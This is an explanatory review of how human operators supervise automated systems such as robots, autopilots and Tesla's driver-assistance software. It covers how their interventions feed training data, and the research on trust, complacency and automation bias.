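# Operators' feedback to automated systems: how it improves safety and how it degrades it

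## Operators, automated systems and the feedback between them

Most automated systems have a person watching them. Pilots watch autopilots, nurses watch infusion pumps, and drivers watch the software that steers their cars, and each can step in when something looks wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, have long examined how well people do this. The question now matters in machine learning too, because engineers train systems on records of these interventions. A driver who grabs the wheel may prevent a collision and also change how the software later drives. But grabbing the wheel can also cause a collision, and the record of it can add false information to the training data.

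Take a robot that assembles cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in _π*0.6_, describe a two-armed machine that picks up a flat sheet, folds it into a box, labels it and puts it in a crate. During some of the runs an expert watches, and when the robot makes a mistake the expert takes over the arms by remote control and shows it how to recover. The recording then joins the data on which the researchers train the next version. For each of two rounds of training they collected 600 runs without help and 360 with interventions, and by the end the robot folded and labelled boxes within its ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. (The corrections can't take all the credit for that, since the runs without help went into the training as well.)

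The expert here is the operator, who supervises an automated system in use and can act on it. The robot's policy is the rule, in this case a large trained model, that it uses to choose its next action from its camera and joint readings. An intervention is the operator stopping, overriding or taking over from the system, and a correction is the action the operator substitutes for the robot's own.

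An operator's correction has two effects. The operator moves the robot's arms and saves the current box, which is the immediate loop. The correction is also recorded, and in the learning loop that recording changes how the robot handles later boxes. Some engineers build the two loops as separate stages. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a robot system with an "Intervention Loop", which hands control back and forth and records the segments, and a "Policy Adaptation" stage, which trains on them. The immediate loop takes seconds, while the learning loop used to take weeks or months but is getting shorter. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) send their robot an updated policy after every five successful attempts, so an operator's corrections at the start of a session can affect the robot's behaviour later in that session.

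The operator does nothing during most of such a recording. When Gu and colleagues had their robot insert a screwdriver bit into a holder, a human controlled 1,432 of the 38,839 recorded time steps, or 3.69%. An operator who doesn't intervene may approve of what the robot is doing, be inattentive or have failed to notice a problem, and the recording is the same in all three cases.

### The channels of feedback

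Operators send feedback mainly through takeovers, overrides, responses to alarms, approvals, ratings and written or spoken reports. Engineers who later review the records can learn quite different things from each.

Of all the kinds of feedback, a takeover records the most about the operator's behaviour, including when they stepped in, the situation, and what they did instead. It doesn't record why they stepped in, so researchers have to assume a reason, and they disagree on which. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the Sirius method treats a takeover both as a demonstration of the right action and as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot, whereas the RLIF method counts the start of the takeover as a penalty and doesn't assume that the correction was good. It seems right not to assume this. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when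 it stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

An override is narrower because the operator changes one decision and leaves the system running, as when a pilot keeps the autopilot on but dials in another altitude. The record contains the decision the operator preferred, but not the operator's state. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) quotes an older observation that people let a computer do most of the work when workloads were light and overrode it much more often when workloads were heavy. The number of overrides therefore partly reflects how busy people were.

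Engineers can learn even less from operators' responses to alarms. An engineer can tell from the record that someone pressed a button at 14:03, but not whether the person understood the alarm, checked the right instrument or just wanted quiet. Bainbridge notes the same weakness in making operators log readings by hand, a classic remedy for inattention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

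Approvals and ratings are judgements on something finished or proposed. In Gu and colleagues' system, the operator confirms at the end of each attempt that the robot completed the task, and only confirmed successes enter the training data. The confirmation covers every step of the attempt, including clumsy ones, and the researchers acknowledge that keeping only successes may bias the selection. Ratings can grade quality more finely, but much of the detail tends to be lost in processing. Amin and colleagues had people judge boxes on damage and on how stably the robot stacked them, then merged the criteria into a single label of success or failure, so a crushed box and a badly stacked one count the same. A judgement on the result also does not show where the mistake occurred. Physical Intelligence (2025), the company behind the robot, gives an example in a post with the same title as the paper.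 A robot that grips the filter handle of an espresso machine at the wrong angle fails only later, when it tries to insert it.

Reports are the only form of feedback that includes operators' reasons, and only when someone writes them down. Bainbridge warned that people report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about the cause of an error.

Tesla has tried for several years to collect drivers' reasons for taking over from its driver-assistance software. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but Tesla states on its page for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the driver is responsible at all times. A driver can take over by braking or steering. From 2023 drivers could send a voice message after an intervention "to help improve Autopilot", according to release notes quoted by Teslarati, a news site about the company. In April 2026 Tesla made feedback compulsory.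 According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026), a prompt stayed on the screen until the driver chose a category or recorded a message. Several drivers said they tapped a random option to clear it. The prompt, which was meant to help improve the software, also interfered with driving because it appeared just after the takeover, when the driver most needed to look at the road.

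The data had some value. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, named parking as the top reason for takeovers and announced that the software would learn owners' parking habits. But Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners, out of irritation, had marked every takeover as "Critical", the category for serious events. Tesla dropped the menu in version 15, in November 2026.

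Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention rate" with that same version. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), a report by the motoring site paultan.org, points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new rate with. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the old figure relied on drivers' own labels. If it did, annoyance had inflated it, and part of the improvement would come from removing the menu. Any count of takeovers also leaves out the failures drivers didn't catch, so it falls when drivers stop paying attention as well as when the car drives better.

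### Four possible outcomes

At any given moment the system is doing the right thing or the wrong thing, and the operator intervenes or stays silent.

| System | Operator | Safety now | Training data later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Intervenes | The operator stops the failure, if quick and skilled enough | A correction for a situation that the policy handles badly; a poor correction teaches a poor habit |
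| Wrong | Stays silent | The failure runs its course | The faulty action can pass for accepted behaviour |
| Right | Intervenes | A needless interruption, and sometimes an accident of the operator's making | A good action counts as a fault |
| Right | Stays silent | The task goes on safely, but the operator gets no practice | A sound example, identical in the log to a missed failure |

Learning from the log is difficult because it records what the operator did but not whether the system was right, so someone has to infer that. Gu and colleagues infer it partly from the outcome, by discarding attempts that failed. This removes many of the errors that operators missed, but not those that happened to do no harm.

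Which row gets the most cases depends on how good the system is. In an invented example, a system takes 100,000 actions and gets 100 of them wrong. Its operator is rather good, catching 90% of the errors and needlessly interrupting only 1% of the correct actions. The operator therefore makes 90 useful interventions and 999 needless ones. A developer who treated every intervention as a sign of a fault in the system would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

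"Right" is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. In Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), the writer describes taking over to back into a parking space near a charger, which the software could not yet do. He usually chose "Preference" from the menu, and says this sent Tesla a false positive, meaning a complaint when he had none. Although the car had done nothing wrong, it had not done what he wanted, and a developer might reasonably want to know that.

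### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In the table, the operator is someone who could, in principle, tell right from wrong and act on it. Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation itself undermines this ability. She wrote her paper a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for operators to be removed to eliminate human error (Strauch, 2017). She wrote about the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck, and used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

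The argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also always leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that they cannot work out how to automate. Broadly, these tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, and researchers have measured the loss. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may therefore control the process no better than a beginner, and must then work out whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. Operators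 have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they should be more skilled and less busy than average.

Operators who take over from an automated system need two kinds of knowledge, according to Bainbridge. The first is a general understanding of the process, which they develop by using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The second is an understanding of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone called in by an alarm has to act without it.

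Operators cannot be relied on to watch an automated system and call for help when it fails. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor the system, and somebody must notice when the alarms fail. A good controller can also hide a developing fault, because it compensates for the drift until it no longer can. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

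Her conclusion is that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which people did better with manual control of a single loop but better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit, so she does not claim that automation always makes performance worse. The strength of her argument also depends on how much time a failure leaves for a response. When there are several minutes to think, manual shutdown can work. When there are only a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and she argues that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She worries most about failures that leave an amount of time between these two.

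A policy that learns from corrections should push its operator further into this position. Each useful correction removes a case that the operator used to handle, and the remaining cases are rarer and probably harder. Gu and colleagues saw the share of human control fall during their session with the screwdriver bit, which they count as a lighter burden on the supervisor. They add that one cannot distinguish learning from other changes over time using the trace alone. By Bainbridge's argument, a lighter burden also has a drawback, because the operator gets less practice.

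### The case for human variability

Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, applied her method to human factors engineering, the field that had adopted it. They accept her ironies but object that the field still treats variation in how people work as a defect to be removed through training, procedures, design or automation. They distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as designers and managers picture it, from work-as-done. The two never match, and people close the gap by adjusting how they work. Hollnagel and Dekker call this variability an "indispensable asset", without which the designed system would not function.

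Their best example comes from an earlier study of operating rooms. Anaesthetic teams had received new monitoring equipment that, as delivered, did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, they relabelled channels, zeroed sensors and rearranged windows until they could follow those changes. They called the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. An engineer who saw only a successful operation would credit the equipment rather than the team's adjustments.

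The other main example, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, supports the thesis less clearly. Software that the pilots did not know about pushed the nose down, and human adaptability did not save the aircraft. Hollnagel and Dekker reply that pilots who had not been told about the software never had the chance to adapt their skills to it. That is persuasive, but it means that people rescue a system only when they know enough about it and have the time. Bainbridge had said much the same. The paper also does not count rescues against the occasions when an operator's improvisation caused harm, so it cannot settle how much freedom operators should have in a given plant or cockpit. It does show why developers should hesitate to treat every departure from the expected as operator error.

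### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for these failures comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They define "use" as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all influence use, but it is difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads the operator to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. It adds cases to the row of the table above where the system is wrong and the operator stays silent. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Disuse leads to needless interventions, and when an operator switches the system off, there is no record of its behaviour for the learning loop to use.

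Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain, as in the first step of Bainbridge's argument. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual, which is disuse in these terms. She thought they did this because the automated job was very boring and carried great responsibility, but gave them no chance to keep up the skills that the responsibility required.

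## How operators come to trust a system and decide whether to intervene

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) bases its account on the distinction between trust and reliance. In its widely used definition, trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system. The operators who switched their plant to manual at night stopped relying on the computer, but they may still have trusted it. Bainbridge's explanation was boredom and responsibility, neither of which is a doubt about the machine.

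Lee and See use a four-step chain from social psychology to connect trust to what operators do. An operator forms beliefs about the system, the beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Factors other than trust also affect what the operator does. For example, a pilot who trusts the autopilot and intends to engage it may not have time, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than flying by hand.

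### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the operator is using it for that. Operators also use one of these to judge another. For example, a nurse who has watched an infusion pump deliver the right dose for a year may conclude that its mechanism is sound without having seen it.

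Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several of these grounds than when it rests on one. Operators of large trained policies can rarely follow how the model reaches an action, so they judge it mostly by its record. By Lee and See's account, a few bad results should then greatly reduce their trust.

Researchers once expected the grounds for trust to develop in a fixed order, starting with the system's performance and ending with a more general faith in it. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported the opposite, with faith mattering early and the sense that the automation was dependable and predictable coming later. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having a written description of the automation's purpose but no history of its performance. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not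 the best predictor of overall trust. The order therefore probably depends on what people know about the system.

More trust isn't necessarily better. Lee and See judge it by how well it matches what the system can do, and they use three terms for the match:

- Calibration is the overall agreement between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds capability invites misuse, and trust that falls short invites disuse.
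- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator who trusts a system that fails once in a thousand times hardly more than one that fails once in ten has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity trusts the software on the motorway but not in a car park, and trusts it less when fog comes down.

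Operators have a harder time judging a policy that learns during use. Gu and colleagues kept updating their robot's policy during a session, so an operator's early opinion of it was soon out of date.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic measurements in 1992 and 1994. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. A subsystem occasionally failed, under manual as well as automatic control. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10 after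 each of 60 trials.

During a fault, the plant delivered a value that differed from the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. Trust fell most in the trial with the fault, then rose again over several trials. When a fault was permanent, trust kept declining until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

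Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the work for cockpits, give the coefficients. Multiplied out, the equation is

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

$T_t$ is trust in trial $t$, and $P_t$ is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. $F_t$ is the size of the fault, coded from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest, and zero when there is none. Trust changes slowly because the first term carries 57% of the last rating into the next. The previous trial's fault has a positive sign because it offsets part of the loss of trust that the first term carries over from that trial.

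Under this equation, if performance holds steady and the largest fault occurs for a single trial, trust drops by about 3 points in that trial, is still half a point down in the next and 0.3 down in the one after. If the fault persists, the loss grows to 3.5 points in the second trial and levels off at about 4.1. Real faults usually lower performance as well, which would add to the loss. Lee and Moray found that including trials more than one back didn't improve the fit.

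Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the model describes one plant, needs the faults and the performance as inputs, and doesn't explain why their effects should simply add up. The model also returns trust to its old level once the fault is gone and performance is back to normal, whereas Lee and See report that trust did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again.

For the history of AI supervision the 1994 result is the more useful one. Operators did not hand over a subsystem whenever their trust passed some fixed mark. They compared trust with confidence in their own manual control. Raeth and Reising give the form of the equation, here in simpler symbols:

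$$A_t = \varphi A_{t-1} + w_1\,(T_t - S_t) + w_2\,B + w_3\,\varepsilon_t$$

$A_t$ is the share of the work left to automatic control, $S_t$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the person's general leaning for or against automation, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. An operator who rates her trust in the controller at 8 out of 10 and her confidence in herself at 9 leans towards manual control, while one who rates them at 5 and 3 leans towards automatic control.

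Other studies fit this. In one that Lee and See review, errors by a car's navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident they knew the way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Self-confidence can therefore be as badly calibrated as trust, and a designer who improves only the operator's understanding of the machine addresses only one side of the comparison operators make between the machine and themselves.

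Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the thesis behind these papers, reports that trust, self-confidence and individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Trust itself explains less than these figures suggest, because the equation also contains the previous trial's allocation, and Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants rarely changed their allocation within a session, even after a failure. When people mostly repeat their previous choice, any model that includes that choice will fit well.

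### An invented example of how trust moves

A simpler rule makes the dynamics easier to see. Let trust run from 0 to 1. After each success it moves 5% of the remaining distance towards 1, and after each failure it loses 40% of its value:

$$T \to T + 0.05\,(1 - T) \quad\text{after a success}, \qquad T \to 0.60\,T \quad\text{after a failure}$$

The rates are invented. If an operator's trust starts at 0.50, twenty successes in a row raise it to about 0.82. One failure then lowers it to about 0.49, slightly below where it started, and the operator must see about twenty more successes before it returns to 0.82.

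Some evidence supports this asymmetry between losing and regaining trust. Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour affects trust most. Riley, a researcher quoted by Raeth and Reising, suggested that a pilot who can do a task by hand will quickly switch off automation that fails and take longer to switch it back on after it recovers.

A rule like this cannot produce calibrated trust. If trust is the operator's estimate of the chance of success, it should average 0.95 for a system that succeeds 95% of the time. Under the invented rates it averages 0.70, and for a system that succeeds 90% of the time it averages 0.53. The average would match the true rate only if a failure moved trust the same fraction of the way towards 0 as a success moves it towards 1. An operator may have good reason to be wary of failures with serious consequences, but can respond by requiring a higher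 chance of success before relying on the system, while keeping the estimate accurate.

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) proposes an update rule that treats success and failure alike. In the model, the operator's belief about the automation's capability moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its actual capability, and the fraction is larger when the interface shows more information. Trust then follows this belief at its own rate, with some random variation, and self-confidence follows the operator's belief about manual control in the same way. The operator's preference has to cross a threshold before control switches between manual and automatic, in either direction. This threshold would help explain why people in the pasteurisation plant rarely changed their settings even though their ratings went up and down.

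Unlike the invented rule, their model accounts for whether an operator can observe the automation's performance without using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they ignore it, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. With automation like the sorter, an operator who switches to manual control gets no new evidence, and in the model her belief drifts back to what it was at the start.

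If the operator whose trust fell to 0.49 has a self-confidence of 0.70, she takes over. Eleven successes would lift her trust back above 0.70, but she can't see any while she is doing the work herself. According to Lee and See, people generally don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. Two operators who differ only slightly at first can therefore end up with one relying fully on the system and the other working fully by hand. If the developer repairs the fault in the meantime, the operator working by hand will learn of it after the other does.

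### Giving up on a system that errs

Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three quarters of a second each. Half the slides contained a soldier in camouflage. The students said whether they had seen a soldier, then learned whether an automated detector had reported one. At the end, they chose whether ten randomly picked trials would be scored on their own answers or the detector's, with each correct answer earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

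The students gave up money to rely on themselves, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the machine fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey isolated that effect in 2015, in the paper that introduced the term "algorithm aversion". They varied whether people saw a statistical model make forecasts before choosing between the model and a human forecaster. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

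High expectations are part of the reason. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an aid was not perfect, then asked them before they started to estimate how many errors it would make in 200 trials. Participants expected about 14 errors from an automated aid and 46 from another person, so an error by the machine is a bigger surprise. People also tend to overrate themselves, which raises their self-confidence relative to their trust in the machine.

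Operators also lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than when it fails at a difficult one, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues' summary of a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues. They probably infer that a system that misses something obvious will do worse on anything hard. This inference is reasonable for a person but less safe for a machine, because the tasks that are hard for a machine are not necessarily the ones that people find hard. An operator who reasons this way may therefore take over the tasks that the system does best.

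Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one, and that people keep relying on faulty automation when they know about the fault in advance. Telling operators where a system fails may therefore preserve more of their reliance than making the failures slightly rarer. Fewer participants also rejected the detector when Dzindolet and her colleagues gave them feedback showing its superior results after every trial, at the end, or both.

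### Why stated trust predicts reliance only loosely

Developers can't predict whether operators will rely on a system from trust ratings alone, because operators don't act only on trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance generally rise together but that the strength of the link varies widely. Operators' self-confidence, their workload and the risk involved explain some of that variation.

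People sometimes reject an automated system's advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Among the students who chose their own answers over the automated detector's, about a sixth said they felt obliged to rely on themselves, and one participant wrote that it seemed more "fair" to be paid for their own performance. Only 23% of participants in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves. The timing of advice also matters. When Dzindolet and colleagues gave the detector's verdict before people answered, people relied on it too much instead of too little, whether it was 60, 75 or 90% accurate. They were wrong on 27% of the trials where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The comparison is indirect because it draws on separate experiments, but the reversal would have been hard to predict from a trust rating.

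A record of interventions can also miss signs of distrust. Operators in Lee's thesis checked controllers more often when they distrusted them, which is sensible and involves no takeover. General attitudes are an even poorer guide. In one monitoring experiment that Lee and See cite, people whose questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those marked as less prone caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, tentatively, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

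Operators also intervene without distrusting the system, which is just as common a problem for anyone interpreting the log. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to find out how the automation behaves. The driver who took over to park near a charger had no complaint about the software. People supervising the simulated robot in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when it stalled, which could reflect impatience as easily as doubt. Sirius, a robot-learning method, treats a takeover as a sign of how far the person trusted the robot, which assumes a closer link between trust and reliance than these studies found. A takeover is better evidence that the operator preferred to act at that moment than of how much they trusted the system.

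Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee point out that studies of how trust settles within teams typically last hours or days. They question whether it settles at all on long missions, where small early differences could lead teams to end up with different levels of trust. The students in the pasteurisation plant used their controllers for six hours, while a car owner may supervise the same software for years, through many updates.

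## Why operators miss the failures of a system that usually works

Employers and manufacturers usually expect operators to keep watching an automated system and step in when it fails. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this. Aviation accident investigators already called the problem complacency, but they applied the term after the event, to crews who had missed something. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they describe as the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance.

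### The 1993 experiments

In two experiments, 40 people ran a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a marker on a target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. The routine caught only some of the malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to catch the rest. For some participants, the share the routine caught stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

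Participants noticed 82% of an automated routine's failures when its reliability varied, and 33% when its reliability was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant condition included routines with low reliability as well as high, so a machine's predictability seems to matter as well as its reliability.

When monitoring the engine was their only task, participants noticed nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other things to do. But each session lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep up effective visual attention, so people who only monitor may not do as well over a night shift.

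A developer who counted interventions would therefore misjudge how often the routine failed. If it failed 100 times for each group, the log would contain 82 interventions from one group and 33 from the other.

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment in 2004 and again found that people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant. But the 1993 routine failed repeatedly, whereas an operator may work with a good system for months before it fails. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to this in 1996 by making the automation fail only once. About half of the participants who had several tasks missed the failure.

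In an earlier experiment, published in 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft and sometimes failed. They found no reliable evidence that using the aid made people worse at detecting conflicts when it failed. The usual explanation is that the participants had only one task, so nothing drew their attention away from the radar. Parasuraman and colleagues provided independent support for this explanation when they removed the competing tasks from their own experiment and found the same result.

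### How neglect reinforces itself

The standard explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of these experiments and similar ones. They argue that complacency is mainly a matter of where people direct their attention. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and operators attend to the manual tasks because those go wrong as soon as the operator stops doing them.

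Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has worked on automation for NASA, uses a simple model of where operators look. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the chance of looking at a particular display as

$$P(\text{look}) = \text{salience} - \text{effort} + \text{expectancy} + \text{value}$$

Salience is how much the display stands out, and effort is how much work it takes to look at it. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is how important the task the display supports is. When an automated system works well, expectancy falls, even if the task matters just as much. Wickens adds that people rarely look at a display that seldom changes and sits at the edge of their view, even if they value what it shows. An engine gauge in a quiet cockpit is an example.

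Neglect can then reinforce itself. When an operator skips a check and nothing happens, she has a little more evidence that the check was unnecessary. She expects failures even less and skips more checks. She learns otherwise only if she notices a failure.

The better the system, the longer this can continue. In an invented example, an operator stops checking for the next 500 actions:

| The system fails once in | Chance that none of the 500 actions fails |
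|---|---|
| 100 actions | under 1% |
| 1,000 actions | 61% |
| 10,000 actions | 95% |

An operator who doesn't monitor the least reliable of these systems will almost certainly have a chance to learn that she should, while one who doesn't monitor the most reliable will probably conclude that she was right not to. Even these figures are optimistic, because operators don't learn from every failure. An operator who isn't watching will miss failures that do no harm and remember them as further good performance.

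Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures changed people's behaviour towards an aid more than good experience did. This fits the evidence that people lose trust faster than they regain it. But a very good system hardly ever fails, so its operators have few failures to notice.

### Following bad advice

Many automated systems also advise the operator, as when a navigation system recommends a turn or a diagnostic aid names a fault. In 1996, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka used the term automation bias for relying on such advice to make decisions instead of thoroughly examining the available information. This bias leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong advice.

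An omission error is hard to distinguish from the missed failures in the 1993 experiments, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of the same shift in attention. A commission error seems different because the operator actively does the wrong thing. The operator may have weighed the evidence and wrongly trusted the computer, or may never have looked at the evidence.

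Manzey's group in Berlin built a simulation that can separate these. Participants supervise a remote space capsule's life-support system, which controls oxygen, pressure, temperature and so on. When something breaks, an aid names the fault, and participants can accept the diagnosis or check it against the readings. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, so the researchers know which readings each participant checked. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to verify the diagnosis.

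In two earlier studies with this simulation, 21% and 75% of participants made a commission error by accepting a false diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the necessary readings made the error.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that, among the exceptions, some people saw the contradictory readings and discounted them. Others opened the right readings but did not take in what they showed, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. In a log of clicks, these last participants would appear to have checked carefully.

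Researchers disagree about whether aids that do more cause more of these errors. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students work by hand or with one of three aids. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Complacency and automation bias did not depend on which aid the students had. In an earlier study, Sarter and Schroeder compared two aids for pilots whose aircraft was icing up. One identified where the ice was forming, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. The harm from wrong advice was larger with the aid that made recommendations. Pilots followed wrong advice even when they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it didn't fit.

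Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite in 2002. People spent more time checking an aid's diagnoses when the aid would act on its own unless they vetoed it. But the veto period gave those participants a fixed amount of time to check, and they also improved with practice, so it is hard to know what caused the difference.

### What practice, training and instructions achieve

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person may not prevent it.

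Training that includes a failure reduces the problem more, but does not remove it. In the Berlin studies, participants who had experienced the aid failing, for example during training, were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Experiencing a failure gives them evidence that the aid can be wrong, which uneventful use does not.

The most demanding test of instructions is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), in which 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing driving automation drove on a test track in Sweden. Special software steered their car and kept its distance behind another car almost perfectly. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. Drivers could take over at any time by steering or braking.

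| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Supervise a car "designed to be capable of driving itself" | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | The car did not brake; 5 drivers hit the bag |
| 60 | Classroom training which stated that the car would not brake for some obstacles | To look at the road, and for half of them also to hold the wheel | The car did not brake; 16 drivers hit the bag or the inflatable car |

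Without reminders, drivers' attention dropped quickly. More than a third of the first 30 drivers took their eyes off the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely fixed this, and in the second experiment nobody looked away for as long as eight seconds.

But drivers who were watching the road still crashed. All five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Explicit training and hands on the wheel did not solve the problem either, since the crash rate was 31% in the second experiment and 27% in the third. The difference means little with so few drivers, and the training may have helped somewhat.

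The drivers did not believe they needed to act. One said he had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. The five who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who avoided the bag. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done.

Even after one failure, some drivers did not expect another. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, about the same share hit the bag. Drivers may have learned little from the drift because the car steered itself back into its lane if they did nothing.

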